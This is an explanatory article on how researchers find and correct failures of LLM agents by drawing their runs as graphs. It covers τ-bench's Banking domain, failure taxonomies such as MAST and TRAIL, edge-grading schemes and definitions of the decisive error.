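# Finding and correcting failures of LLM agents with graphs of their runs

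## What an agent run is and why its failures are hard to trace

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes text and produces a likely continuation of it. An LLM agent is software that runs such a model in a loop and lets it take actions, such as looking up an order, editing a file or closing a bank account. Agents often fail at tasks that take many steps, and the step that ruins an attempt may come long before anyone notices a problem. One family of methods represents the attempt as a graph of its steps and the links between them, uses the graph to find the faulty step, and then corrects the agent during a further attempt. *AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines the search for the fault and the correction in a single system. Most research of this kind, including *AgentTether*, is recent and available only as preprints, so the results are largely the developers'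 own measurements.

### Runs, traces and outcome checks

The model at the centre of an agent needs tools to access outside systems such as a bank's database. A tool is a function with a name and a set of arguments, which developers provide and ordinary software executes. To deposit a cheque, the model writes a request, known as a tool call, that names the tool and states the amount. The software around the model executes the call and adds the result, a confirmation or an error message, to the text that the model reads next. A step is one such cycle, consisting of what the agent saw, its reasoning, its action and the result. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the first instruction to the end, and a trace is the recorded sequence of the run's model outputs, tool calls and tool results.

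Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, write a run as a sequence of alternating states and actions, (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …), that ends when the system stops. Each action leads to the next state with a certain probability. A function Z assigns the whole run a 1 if it failed and a 0 if it succeeded. This value comes from a test called an outcome check, which may be a suite of unit tests for a coding agent or a comparison with a known answer for a research agent. Failures are hard to trace in large part because a run may contain dozens of actions and the outcome check returns a single bit for all of them. The trace also records only what the agent saw of each state, not the state itself. An agent working for a bank, for example, knows the accounts only through its tools' replies and what the customer says.

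A graph is a set of nodes and the edges that join some of them. When the nodes are the steps of a run, an execution edge records which step followed which, or which agent passed control to which. A dependency edge records that a step used something an earlier step produced, or that the person drawing the graph assumes it did. Suppose an agent looks up an account number in step 2 and needs it in step 9. A dependency edge joins the two steps directly, so someone who finds a wrong number in step 9 can go straight back to step 2 without reading the six steps between them in the trace.

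Some methods that use such graphs identify the step where a run went wrong, while others score how likely the whole run is to have failed. Researchers often evaluate these scores by ROC-AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector scores a random failed run above a random successful one. Guessing gives a ROC-AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

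### τ-bench and its Banking domain

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. Zhao and colleagues used τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents that the company Sierra has maintained since June 2024. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a separate language model plays the customer. The agent has a written policy to follow and tools that read from and write to a database. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state it should have reached. Yao and colleagues caution that a pass may be necessary but not sufficient for a good run. An agent can reach the right final state and still have skipped something that the policy required.

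The 2024 benchmark had two domains, retail and airline. Zhao and colleagues report on three, with 114 Retail, 50 Airline and 97 Banking tasks, and cite only the 2024 paper for all of them. The Banking tasks are much newer. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) introduced the domain in *τ-Knowledge* as an extension of the original benchmark, and Sierra released it in *𝜏³-Bench*, which it dates to March 18, 2026. Zhao and colleagues use the same number of Banking tasks as that release. Their agent also searches the bank's documents through the setting AllTools, which is the release's default according to Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, the documentation of a separate implementation. Harbor's *sierra-research/tau3-bench* (2026) lists 375 tasks in four domains for the release, and the 261 tasks of Zhao and colleagues are those of every domain except telecom.

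Banking is a different sort of test from the older domains because its policy is scattered over 698 documents instead of being in one flat file. Shi and colleagues report that a task requires 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls on average, with a maximum of 33 calls. A further 51 tools are missing from the agent's initial list, and the agent has to find them in the documents and unlock them before it can use them. The best model at the time of release solved 25.5% of the tasks in a single attempt, and no model solved more than 39.7% even when given exactly the right documents. Barres, on his *news* page, put the best result at 37.4% by May 2026.

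The first attempts in the AgentTether experiments show the same gap. Qwen3.7-max failed 26 of 114 Retail tasks and 14 of 50 Airline tasks, but 83 of 97 Banking tasks. Banking, the newest domain, therefore accounts for two thirds of the failures to repair, so an overall repair figure for τ-bench mostly reflects results on Banking.

Scoring a Banking run involves little subjective judgment. *Learning on the Job* (2026), which uses the same 97 tasks, describes the scoring as fully deterministic for all but one of them, with no language model as judge. But a run can still fail when the agent did everything right, because the simulated customer can invent a detail or contradict itself. Shi and colleagues had two annotators check 194 conversations for such errors, and they found them in only 4. GPT-5.2 played the customer in those conversations, whereas Zhao and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Pro,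 so the error rate in their runs may not be as low.

### The $25 cheque

Zhao and colleagues use one Banking task to illustrate what repair involves. The agent must post a $25 cheque and then close the customer's Green account, one of the fictional bank's checking accounts. The account cannot be closed while the deposit is outstanding.

The agent calls the tool `deposit_check` without the argument `check_amount`, so the call fails and the cheque stays unposted. The agent then repeats the same malformed call, which fails again. It can't complete `close_account` until the cheque is deposited, so the run fails.

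Next the agent tries to repair its own work by reflecting on the failed run, but it concludes that something is wrong with the account information and repeats the malformed call. A human operator instead recalls the loop from the first run and recognises that the call lacks the amount. The operator supplies it through corrected guidance, then watches the order of the steps so that the closure happens only after the deposit has posted.

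The agent's wrong diagnosis is understandable. Anyone who reads the trace from its end sees an account that won't close, and naturally suspects a problem with the account first. The actual mistake is earlier in the trace. Zhao and colleagues looked for this pattern in their Banking failures, using the list of required actions that comes with each task. In 78 of the 83 failed runs, the agent got at least one required action wrong or left it out. The first of these violations came before the point of final failure in 62 of the 78 runs, by a median of 4 required steps and a maximum of 26. A first violation was also followed by 3.2 others on average, so the trouble may not have begun where it is most visible in the trace. The first violation is probably close to the cause in most runs, but nobody reran the tasks with only that action corrected to make sure.

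The cheque failure is relatively easy to trace because the faulty call itself returns an error. Failures can be harder to see, as in a sample task from Shi and colleagues. A customer asks the agent to close a Bronze savings account, open a business checking account, close an Evergreen checking account and open a new personal savings account, in that order. The bank's policy refuses business checking to anyone who has a closed account on record. It also requires a customer to have an account at least 14 days old before opening the new savings account, and once Evergreen is closed the only remaining account is 12 days old. An agent that follows the customer's order will therefore fail to open either account, although neither closure looks irregular at the time. The rule that links the first closure to the business checking refusal is in a policy document that the agent may never have opened.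 A dependency edge between those two steps would be correct, but the tool results in the trace may not contain the evidence for it.

### Why repairing a run is unlike repairing a program

In automatic program repair, an older field, the faulty code stays the same during the repair, and a test shows whether a patch has helped. Zhao and colleagues argue that agent runs generally have neither advantage.

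An agent may succeed at a task today and fail at the same task tomorrow, because its runs are not deterministic. Benchmarks in the τ-bench family measure this with pass^k, the probability that an agent solves a task in all k independent trials. In one configuration that Shi and colleagues tested, GPT-5.2 solved 24.7% of the Banking tasks on a single trial and 13.4% on all four trials. The two numbers would be equal if every task either always succeeded or always failed, and the second would be about 0.4% if every task had the same one-in-four chance on each trial. The actual result lies between these extremes, so the agent solves some tasks reliably and others only some of the time. When a failed task succeeds after a correction, the correction may therefore have worked, or the agent may have avoided the error by chance.

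A run also changes things outside itself, and some of those changes are hard to reverse. Researchers can throw away a bad patch to a program or restore a benchmark's database before the next attempt, but a bank may be unable to undo the damage when an agent closes the wrong customer's account. This is one reason to correct errors during a run, before they do damage, as well as afterward.

Somebody had to write down the correct final database for each of the 97 Banking tasks, but nobody does that for an ordinary customer's request, so there is no such test for it. Even where an outcome check exists, it doesn't show which step caused the failure, and finding out by hand is slow. Zhang and colleagues asked three experts in AI agents to name the responsible agent and step in 184 failures of systems in which several agents work together. The experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on it, or about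 27 minutes per failure, and between 15% and 30% of each expert's annotations were uncertain. Some of that time went on checking the agents' work. If an agent had failed to find a fact on the web, the annotator had to visit the same pages to see whether the fact was there. Many runs also contained several mistakes, by several agents, and not all of them affected the outcome. The experts had to decide which mistake had caused the failure, and Zhang and colleagues concede that judging how severe a mistake is can be subjective.

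The human operator in the cheque example overcame these difficulties with a good memory and close attention to one customer, but people can't follow thousands of runs a day that way. Software that takes over the work has to record the run and draw it as a graph, find the step that went wrong, and test whether that diagnosis is right. It then has to correct the agent in a further run, decide at each point whether stepping in would do more good than harm, and measure how many failures it has actually repaired.

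## Kinds of failure a monitor has to catch

A monitor is software that reads a run, live or afterwards, and flags what went wrong. It needs a definition of a mistake because many steps that look odd in a trace don't affect the outcome, and some steps that ruin a run look normal.

### Anomalies, errors and failures

*From Anomalies to Failures* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes anomalies, errors and failures, where earlier work often called all three errors. An anomaly is a surface irregularity in a run, such as a repeated tool call or needlessly long reasoning. An error is a wrong step that contributes to a bad outcome, such as leaving out a constraint or misusing a tool. A failure is the bad outcome itself, such as a wrong answer or an unfinished task.

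The $25 cheque run contains a failure, an error and an anomaly. The agent calls `deposit_check` without an amount, makes the same call again, and never manages to close the Green account. The open account is the failure. The missing amount is an error because, if the agent had supplied it on a third attempt, the deposit could have posted and the closure could have followed. The agent would then have lost only a little time to the two failed calls. The repeated call is easy to spot in the trace, but it is an anomaly because the cheque would have stayed unposted even if the agent had made the malformed call only once.

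Repetition can be harmful, though. An agent that repeats a deposit after the first one has succeeded may credit the cheque twice. Distinguishing harmful repeats from harmless ones requires knowing whether the tool changes anything and whether the earlier call worked.

Yang and colleagues build this distinction into the graphs drawn by their diagnostic system, CEG-Agent. Every error must have a path of causal edges to a failure, and anomalies have no causal edges. Their benchmark applies the scheme to 100 failed runs by the model GLM-4.6 on customer-service, web-research and software-repair tasks. The graphs contain 391 errors and 253 anomalies, so about 39% of the flagged items had no causal role in the failure.

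LLM agents produced these annotations by drafting each graph and disputing it until none objected. Eight human experts then annotated the same runs. On a scale of 0 to 100 that tolerates differences in wording, their graphs and the agents' agreed at 88.1 on anomalies and 76.3 on errors. Agreement on the exact links from one error to another was only 20.1. That low agreement is a weakness in the scheme, since an irregularity counts as an error only because of its causal links.

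### What went wrong in 83 Banking runs

Zhao and colleagues classified their 83 failed Banking runs by the first required action that the agent violated. In 65% of the runs, the agent used a wrong argument or procedure, and in 29% it left out a required action. In the remaining 6% (5 runs), the agent violated no required action and failed only in what it told the customer.

In the other 78 runs, the first violation usually came well before the final failure, so a monitor that selects the last visible mistake would often find a consequence instead of the cause. Counting mistakes is also unreliable, because 76% of these runs violated more than one required action, and the violations may cluster far from the original mistake. In 16 of the 78 runs, however, the first violation was also the point of failure, so reading the trace from its end would have found it.

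All of these labels depend on the benchmark's list of correct actions. A "required step" is an entry on that list, and the agent may go through many cycles of its own between two entries. Suppose the agent misreads a policy document early on and acts on the misreading ten steps later. The list has an entry for the action but none for the misreading, so the first recorded violation comes ten steps after the mistake. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may actually go wrong before the first violated action. The labels may also miss a harmful action that isn't on the list, unless it prevents a listed one.

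### Two taxonomies: MAST and TRAIL

The Banking categories describe one model's failures in one domain. Two research groups have built broader taxonomies by having people read traces from several kinds of agent.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied systems in which several agents divide the work. Six experts read 150 traces from five such systems without a prepared list of failures, and stopped when further reading turned up no new kinds of failure. Each expert spent more than 20 hours. The resulting Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) has 14 failure modes in three categories.

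| Category | Failure modes, with their shares |
|---|---|
| System design issues (44.2%) | Disobeying the task specification 11.8%; disobeying the agent's role 1.5%; repeating steps 15.7%; losing the conversation history 2.8%; not recognising that the task is complete 12.4% |
| Inter-agent misalignment (32.3%) | Restarting the conversation 2.2%; not asking for clarification 6.8%; derailing from the task 7.4%; withholding information 0.8%; ignoring another agent's input 1.9%; acting against one's own stated reasoning 13.2% |
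| Task verification (23.5%) | Finishing too early 6.2%; little or no verification 8.2%; incorrect verification 9.1% |

The shares add up to 100%, so they appear to be proportions of all labels assigned, not of all runs. The shares in the last two rows come from *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which presents them as rates in its own runs. But its figures for the first category match those of Cemri and colleagues, so the shares it reports are probably MAST's and not an independent measurement.

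To test the definitions, three annotators labelled 15 of the traces in three rounds and revised the taxonomy after each round. They reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But they had spent about ten hours settling their disagreements, and the traces came from the same collection as the taxonomy. Kappa was 0.79 on two systems from outside that collection, which is a better guide to how consistently people can apply the labels to new runs. Cemri and colleagues then had a language model, OpenAI's o1, label 1,642 traces. In a test against the human experts, its kappa was 0.77 and it found 77% of the failure modes they had marked.

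Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, also recorded where in the trace each error occurred. Four annotators with experience in software engineering and debugging labelled 148 traces, from agents that answered research questions or fixed software bugs. They found 841 errors, or 5.68 per trace. The taxonomy has three areas:

- Reasoning errors include invented facts, misread tool results, a poor choice of tool and badly formatted output.
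- System execution errors include rate limits, failed authentication and faulty configuration.
- Planning and coordination errors include lost context, repeated tool calls and drift from the goal.

Deshpande and colleagues report high agreement between annotators on a separate set of 63 traces.

Formatting errors and ignored instructions make up 353 of the 841 errors. The share is this high partly because Deshpande and colleagues gave the coding agent extra rules, such as limits on output length, to provoke mistakes. About 44% of the errors in this group had a low impact. In one of them, the agent printed the first 20 characters of a file listing instead of the first 20 entries. Under the definitions of Yang and colleagues, such an error is an anomaly unless it contributed to a failure.

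The taxonomies also treat repetition differently from those definitions. Repeating steps is the most common failure mode in MAST, and TRAIL has a "Resource Abuse" category for repeated tool calls. A detector that flagged the second malformed call in the cheque run would therefore score well on either set of labels, even if it did not notice that the amount was missing.

Researchers were still using both taxonomies in 2026. Cemri and colleagues published MAST at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. *EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, 2026) used MAST and TRAIL to test a method for finding several related errors in one trace. With that method, GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model, scored only 9.48% for naming both the category and the location of errors in TRAIL's research traces, and 0% in its coding traces. More capable models may do better, but the labels are not easy to reproduce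 automatically.

MAST doesn't fit every new case, either. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares three case studies with MAST. In one, the agents converged on a midpoint, which doesn't cleanly match any single failure mode. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that MAST mainly covers faults introduced at design time, such as ambiguous prompts, and misses failures that develop silently during operation. It also quotes older shares for MAST's three categories (41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30%), so MAST percentages can be compared only when they come from the same version.

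### Failures that leave a mark in the graph

For a monitor that works from a graph, a failure's category matters less than whether the failure changes the nodes or edges. A wrong argument is easy to find when the tool rejects it, because the step then contains an error message. But if the agent enters a valid account number for the wrong account, the tool may accept it. The dependency edges can still help, because they lead back to the step that supplied the number. If no earlier step supplied it, the agent may have made it up.

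A missing action is harder to detect because the graph only contains steps that took place. The monitor has to compare the run with something else, such as a list of required actions, a set of successful runs, or a rule that deposits must post before an account closes. Missing actions account for 29% of the failures in Banking.

Agents also act on outdated information. Suppose an agent reads a balance in step 4, transfers money in step 7 and relies on the old balance in step 10. The order of the steps looks normal, but a dependency edge runs directly from step 4 to step 10, bypassing the transfer that made the balance obsolete. To show this problem, the graph has to record what each step changed as well as what it read. Related mistakes are hard to find by reading alone. When Deshpande and colleagues asked eight language models to find errors in TRAIL's traces, nearly all scored zero on the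 category for lost context and forgotten instructions.

Loops are the easiest pattern to detect because the agent repeatedly calls the same tool with the same arguments. Even a loop that doesn't affect the answer can be expensive. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* cites a catalogue of 63 incidents in production, which include runaway loops, unlimited retries and exhausted budgets.

When an agent drifts from its task, the graph may contain a series of steps whose results no later step uses. This pattern is only weak evidence of an error, because legitimate exploration also produces it. For example, an agent may open three irrelevant documents before it finds the right one.

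When a run finishes too early, its graph can show a path to the end that skips a necessary step. Cemri and colleagues found an example in ChatDev, a system whose agents play the staff of a software company. The agent playing the chief product officer could end a conversation without the chief executive's agreement. When the researchers changed the workflow to give the chief executive the final say, they measured a 9.4% increase in task success.

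Information can also get lost when one agent hands work to another. In another trace from Cemri and colleagues, a phone agent doesn't pass on the required username format, and the supervising agent doesn't request it. The login fails repeatedly, and the task fails. An execution edge connects the two agents, but no dependency edge carries the username format between them. A monitor can recognize the missing edge as a problem only if it has information that the supervisor needed the format, so the failed logins are the more obvious sign. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies such problems in more detail and allows several labels per run, because the causes often interact. It covers only runs with incorrect outcomes, so it can't establish how often the same communication problems occur in successful runs.

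Errors can also cause or amplify other errors. In the graphs of Yang and colleagues, 33.2% of the errors are root errors, 39.6% are consequences of earlier errors, and 27.1% are classed as amplifying one another. Hou and colleagues look for similar chains between categories of error by checking whether one category usually precedes another and makes it more likely. They then test some of the links by repairing the earlier error. If a chain is real, correcting only its last error leaves the source in place, and the agent may fail again in a different way.

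### Failures with no structural sign

A plausible false statement may not show up in the structure of a graph. Suppose a banking agent makes all the required tool calls successfully and in the right order, but then tells the customer that an account has no monthly fee when it does. The mistake is in the content of that message, so a monitor has to compare the message with the bank's documents to find it. An invented tool result is easier to catch, because the graph contains no call that could have produced it.

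TRAIL has categories for both kinds of invention, but MAST has no failure mode for false statements themselves. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that some failures come from limitations of the underlying model, such as hallucination, but they concentrate on failures that better system design could prevent. *LumiMAS* (2025) associates hallucination with MAST modes such as task derailment and a mismatch between reasoning and action. These are effects that a false statement may have on later steps, so a false statement at the end of a run can't cause them.

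A complete set of edges can make weak evidence look sound. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes a case in which agents worked in sequence to estimate a probability. The later agents didn't check whether the earlier ones had found anything substantive, and the system committed to a confident estimate. Each handover would look normal in a graph, because a dependency edge records that one agent used another's output but not whether that output was any good.

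Sometimes even a reader of the whole trace can't find the cause of a failure. Yang and colleagues had agents annotate each trace without seeing its outcome check, and the agents found no causal error in 15 of the 100 failed runs. Ten of those 15 were among the 36 customer-service runs. The rate may have been different in the original pool of 150 candidate runs, because Yang and colleagues discarded every run on which the agents couldn't reach consensus.

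## Recording a run and drawing it as a graph

To draw a run as a graph, developers have to capture its events, group them into steps and decide which steps to connect. Capturing and grouping are mostly routine software work. Connecting the steps is harder, because a trace records their order but not which earlier results the model used.

Several older fields have methods for similar problems, but these don't transfer directly to agents. Program dependence graphs, introduced in the 1980s, link each statement of a program to the statements that can affect it. Dynamic slicing, from the same decade, keeps only the statements that affected a chosen value in one execution. Provenance records describe which data and activities produced a piece of data, and the World Wide Web Consortium published a standard model for them, PROV, in 2013. Distributed tracing follows a single request through the many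 services of a large computer system. A slicing tool can tell which values a statement read because a program refers to its variables by name, but a language model receives the whole conversation as text, and its output doesn't reliably show which passages it relied on.

### Capturing the events

An agent usually calls its model through a software library. While the agent is running, AgentTether, a system by Zhao and colleagues, replaces the library's main functions, such as `chat.completions.create`, with wrapped versions. Each wrapper records the request, passes it to the original function and records the response. AgentTether removes the wrappers when the session ends, and the agent's code doesn't change. Zhao and colleagues cite Google's distributed tracing system, Dapper, as their inspiration.

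AgentTether records model calls, tool calls and tool results in order in one list, with the full content of each. In the cheque run, a log of only tool names and times would show two failed calls to `deposit_check`, but not that both lacked `check_amount`. AgentTether also links each step to other operational records, such as timings, performance metrics and system logs.

The hooks cover only library functions AgentTether recognises, so a model call that goes through other software may not be recorded. They also capture what passes between the model and its tools, but not what happens inside a tool. When `close_account` refuses a request, the trace contains the refusal but may omit the bank records the tool checked first. Developers have to add logging to the tool to capture those records.

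### Grouping events into steps

One decision produces several events, which AgentTether combines into a step (Zhao and colleagues call it a "transition unit"). In the second deposit attempt of the cheque run, the observation includes the error from the first attempt, and the belief is the reasoning the model wrote before calling the tool again. The action is `deposit_check` without an amount, and the feedback is the same error.

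AgentTether then labels the step with its status, the tool, the apparent purpose of the call, and an error signature that identifies the kind of error. It lists any artifacts the step produced, such as an account number or a retrieved record. It later uses the error signatures and artifacts to determine which steps to connect. The agent's stated belief is useful for diagnosis but needs some caution, since a model's written reasoning may leave out what led to the action.

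### Choosing the edges

Zhao and colleagues call their graph a Critical Transition Graph. Execution edges connect each step to the next, and dependency edges connect steps that share some underlying state, such as the same artifact or error signature. This definition of dependency is broad enough to connect the two malformed deposit calls, which share an error signature, even if the second call used nothing from the first. Such an edge helps software recognise a loop, but it isn't evidence that information passed between the steps.

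*AGENTTRACE* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of edge for systems with several agents. Sequential edges join consecutive actions by the same agent, communication edges join the sending of a message to its receipt, and data edges join an action that produces data to one that consumes it. The software finds data edges by tracking references to variables. Wang calls the result a causal graph, although 61% of the edges are sequential, 27% are communication edges and only 12% are data edges. The average graph has 14.2 edges, of which fewer than two are data edges. Following the edges backward therefore mostly retraces the order of events. These figures come from 550 synthetic scenarios of 8 to 15 actions each, and real logs may have a different mix.

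*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIEF, a system that builds a graph with several levels. A language model divides the trace into subtasks, guided by two similar worked examples from a collection of 198. The model checks the subtasks against the trace, then summarises what each agent observed, thought, did and produced in each one. Edges join consecutive subtasks, agents within a subtask, and steps that pass data to each other.

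The edges between subtasks and between agents carry if-then patterns, which are hypotheses about how an error would spread. One such pattern is that if one agent's reasoning contains a hallucination, the next agent's result will contain wrong data. An edge between steps records the specific output of one step and the matching input of another, such as a distance of 30, so it is much easier to check against the trace.

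*AgentGraph* (Wu, Cho and colleagues, demonstrated at AAAI 2026) uses a schema similar to PROV. The nodes are agents, tasks, tools, inputs, outputs and people. The edges are relations such as an agent using a tool, a task producing an output, or a person intervening in a task. A language model extracts these items from sections of the trace, and the software merges the sections and removes duplicates. This layout suits an auditor who wants to know where an output came from, but it may be less suitable for finding a loop, because two identical calls could become a single relation between the agent and the tool.

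Developers also choose between fixed rules and a language model for drawing the edges. *CausalFlow* (2026) logs edges by rule while the agent runs. For example, a tool response depends on its call, and a reasoning step depends on the previous reasoning step and any observations it refers to. *CockpitHAT* (2026), a system for agents in car cockpits, matches patterns and named entities in the text. This matching always produces the same graph from the same trace. It is fast if the software limits how far back it looks, but the software can then miss the long-range links that make a dependency graph useful.

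A language model can find links that no fixed pattern would match, but the links it finds depend heavily on how its prompt defines them. *ASCon* (2026) prompts the model to add an edge when a later step uses an earlier step's content, responds to it, or relies on a goal or context that the earlier step set. The last condition could link the step that states the task to almost every later step. To guard against false links, *FALAT* (2026) lets the model label a pair of steps "no_influence" when the later step doesn't use the earlier one's output, or "redundancy" when the later step only repeats information. *DeFA* (2026) combines links based on message roles and formats with links based on meaning, and requires every edge to point forward in time.

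### Observed, declared and inferred edges

Two graphs can look identical even though one rests on logged evidence and the other on guesses. Zhao (2026), in *GRADE*, who is not the Zhao of AgentTether, addresses this by attaching a grade to each dependency edge:

- An observed edge records an access that the trace shows, as when a coding agent edits a named file that it opened earlier.
- A declared edge comes from added logging of what each step read and wrote.
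- An inferred edge has no access record behind it and rests on a stated assumption.

GRADE writes a run as a graph G = (V, E_X, E_D, τ, t, σ). The nodes V are agents, decisions, tool calls, and resources such as files or database rows. E_X and E_D are the execution and dependency edges, τ gives each node its type, and t gives its time. σ assigns each dependency edge one of the three grades. Execution edges need no grade because software can read them directly from the trace. A dependency edge from u to v requires t(u) < t(v), so a step can't depend on something that happened later.

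An observed edge shows that two steps had access to the same resource, but it doesn't prove that the later step relied on the earlier one. For example, when an agent changes a database record, Zhao's rule for τ-bench links that change to every earlier database read, because the trace doesn't show which read the agent used. If the agent read five records and relied on one, four of the five observed edges link the change to reads it didn't rely on.

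Other observed edges follow narrower rules. For coding and web agents, Zhao links each access to the most recent earlier access to the same resource. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, a step links to the most recent earlier step that produced an identifier it uses. The typical edge spans 14.5 steps on τ-bench and 3.5 on τ²-bench. Much of that gap probably reflects the linking rule rather than how agents use information, though the runs differ too. An edge's grade is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the rule that produced the edge.

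The weakest assumption for inferred edges is full history, under which every step used every earlier step. A run of n steps then has n(n − 1)/2 dependency edges, or 406 for 29 steps, the median run length in Zhao's τ-bench data. These edges depend only on the number of steps, so they don't show what the agent used. In the six collections of runs with observed edges, the typical graph has between 0.1% and 1.8% as many edges as full history would give. *CausalFlow* also assumes full history in its formal model, although its software logs narrower links.

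For some traces, there is no better option than full history. Who&When, the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues built from their annotated failures, doesn't record what each step read or wrote. Zhao applied full history to 126 of its runs and found that the number of earlier steps a step depends on is its position in the run. The dependency edges therefore only repeat the order of events, even though they make the graph look detailed.

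Even if someone could prove that a step relied on earlier information, that would not show that the information justified the step. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), separates what influenced an outcome from the evidence that supports it. For example, a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it. Influence matters most for diagnosing failures, and the most direct way to test it is to change the earlier step and run the agent again. Hou and colleagues do this for selected links between errors. GRADE has no grade for links that have passed such a test. Zhao has also tested only whether each grade, taken as a whole layer, helps predict failure, and has not tested the grades in graphs that mix observed and inferred edges.

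### The cheque run as a graph

A simplified version of the $25 cheque run has four steps. It assumes that the customer states the amount at the start and that both banking tools take an account number.

1. The customer asks the agent to deposit a $25 cheque and close the Green account. The agent looks up the account and receives its number.
2. The agent calls `deposit_check` with the account number but no amount, and the tool returns an error.
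3. The agent repeats the call and gets the same error.
4. The agent calls `close_account`, and the tool refuses because the deposit is outstanding.

| Edge | Type | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 | Execution | The order of the steps in the trace | None needed |
| 1 → 2, 1 → 3 and 1 → 4 | Dependency | Each later call contains the account number from step 1 | Observed |
| 2 – 3 | Shared error signature (a dependency edge in AgentTether) | Both calls return the same error | None, because the match doesn't show that step 3 used anything from step 2 |
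| 3 → 4 | Dependency | The tool refuses the closure because the deposit is outstanding | Inferred, on the assumption that the failed call left it outstanding |

The search for the cause starts at step 4. The only observed dependency edge into that step comes from the account lookup, which worked. Someone who followed it would suspect the account information, which is the same wrong diagnosis the agent made when it reflected on its run. The inferred edge leads to the failed deposit in step 3, and the shared error leads from there to step 2, where the deposit first failed. That call omitted the `check_amount` argument.

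The customer's message in step 1 contains the amount, but no dependency edge links it to step 2. To detect the gap, the monitor needs the tool's definition, which lists the amount as a required argument. It can then search the earlier observations for a value that fits.

Whether the graph contains the crucial edge from step 3 to step 4 depends on the linking rule. Under Zhao's rules for τ-bench and τ²-bench, the closure would link only to the account lookup, because the rejected deposit neither read a record nor produced an identifier. If a rejected call counts as access, Zhao's rule for coding and web agents could link the closure to step 3, because both calls name the Green account. That edge would be observed, but it would show only that both calls concerned the same account.

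More logging could provide better evidence. The edge would be declared if the bank's tools recorded that the earlier call tried to change the pending deposits and that the closure read them. Logging only successful changes would not be enough, because the earlier call was rejected and changed nothing.

### Faults in the log and the graph

Missing log entries are the simplest fault, and they can leave a step without any dependency edges. In Zhao's data, 18% of the τ-bench runs and 12.3% of the runs by the coding agent SWE-agent had no dependency edge. Those logs may still be complete, because an agent may have used nothing that the linking rule covers. A tool result with no matching call is clearer evidence of a gap. An account number that appears in a call but nowhere earlier may also indicate a missing entry, or the agent may have invented it.

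Wang's experiments with AgentTrace assume accurate logs, which production systems may not have. Someone could also alter a log after the run, and in their survey, Wang and colleagues found little reporting of records that would reveal such tampering.

A language model that draws the graph can invent edges. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that hallucinated edges in CHIEF may affect its final diagnosis. CHIEF's prompt templates for edges also include the correct answer to the task. This answer shows how the run should have ended, so the model may find links that fit the failure. CHIEF's experiments include a setting without the answer, which is closer to ordinary use.

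A reader can often detect an invented edge by checking it against the trace. For a step edge in CHIEF, the recorded data should appear in both the earlier step's output and the later step's input. AgentGraph makes such checks easier by linking every node and edge to exact lines of the trace, which Wu and colleagues say reduces the risk of hallucination. But they don't report how many extracted edges are wrong, and a real line may not support the relation the model drew from it. Another check is to extract the graph twice from the same trace and look more closely at edges that appear in only one version, although the model can make the same mistake both times.

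Rules that match names and values have the opposite weakness, because they miss links expressed in ordinary prose. Suppose an agent reads in a policy document that customers must wait 14 days before opening a savings account, and later tells a customer to come back next week. No identifier or variable connects the two steps, so a rule that tracks references would probably draw no edge. A language model might find the link by comparing the meaning of the two passages, if both are in the log. If the connection was in reasoning that the model's provider doesn't return, neither method can observe it directly. The usual sign of a missed link is a decision that depends on specific facts but has no dependency edge leading into it.

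More complete logs reduce these gaps but contain more private information. AgentTether records the full content of every request and response, which for a bank can include names, balances and account numbers. Zhao warns in GRADE that the added logs used for declared edges can also contain sensitive data, and recommends that organisations record as little as possible and restrict access to the logs. Searching stored traces for account numbers or passwords will find some of the sensitive data.

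Replacing each account number with its own random code throughout the log would help protect customers while preserving the links between the cheque run's account lookup and the later calls. Deleting the numbers would remove those links. The text around a code may still identify the customer, so the log still needs protection.

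## Locating the step where a run went wrong

Even when a graph's edges are accurate, several steps usually could have caused the failure. In the cheque run, the edges lead back from the refused closure to two malformed deposits and an account lookup. To choose among them, researchers need a definition of the step at fault and a method for finding it.

### The decisive error

Zhang and colleagues define the step at fault by imagining a correction. Take a failed run τ, so that Z(τ) = 1, in which agent i makes a mistake at step t. Replace the mistaken action with a correct one, keep every earlier step, and adjust the later actions to fit. Call the result τ′. The mistake is decisive if the correction turns failure into success:

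Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0; otherwise Δ(i, t) = 0.

When several mistakes meet this condition, the decisive error is the earliest one, the pair (i, t) with the smallest t for which Δ(i, t) = 1. Three mistakes meet it in the cheque run. The agent could have rescued the run by supplying the amount in step 2 or step 3, or by making a correct deposit in step 4 instead of trying to close the account. The decisive error is therefore the mistake in step 2.

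How a definition treats later actions can change which step counts as the decisive error. Suppose an agent misreads a balance in step 3, rereads it correctly in step 5, and enters a wrong account number in step 8. Zhang and colleagues adjust the later actions "to ensure correctness", which would also repair step 8. Read literally, their definition makes the harmless misreading in step 3 the decisive error. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, instead let the run continue from the correction. The agent would then probably still enter the wrong number, so step 8 would be decisive. This is closer to what Zhang and colleagues' annotators did, since they looked for mistakes that led directly to the failure.

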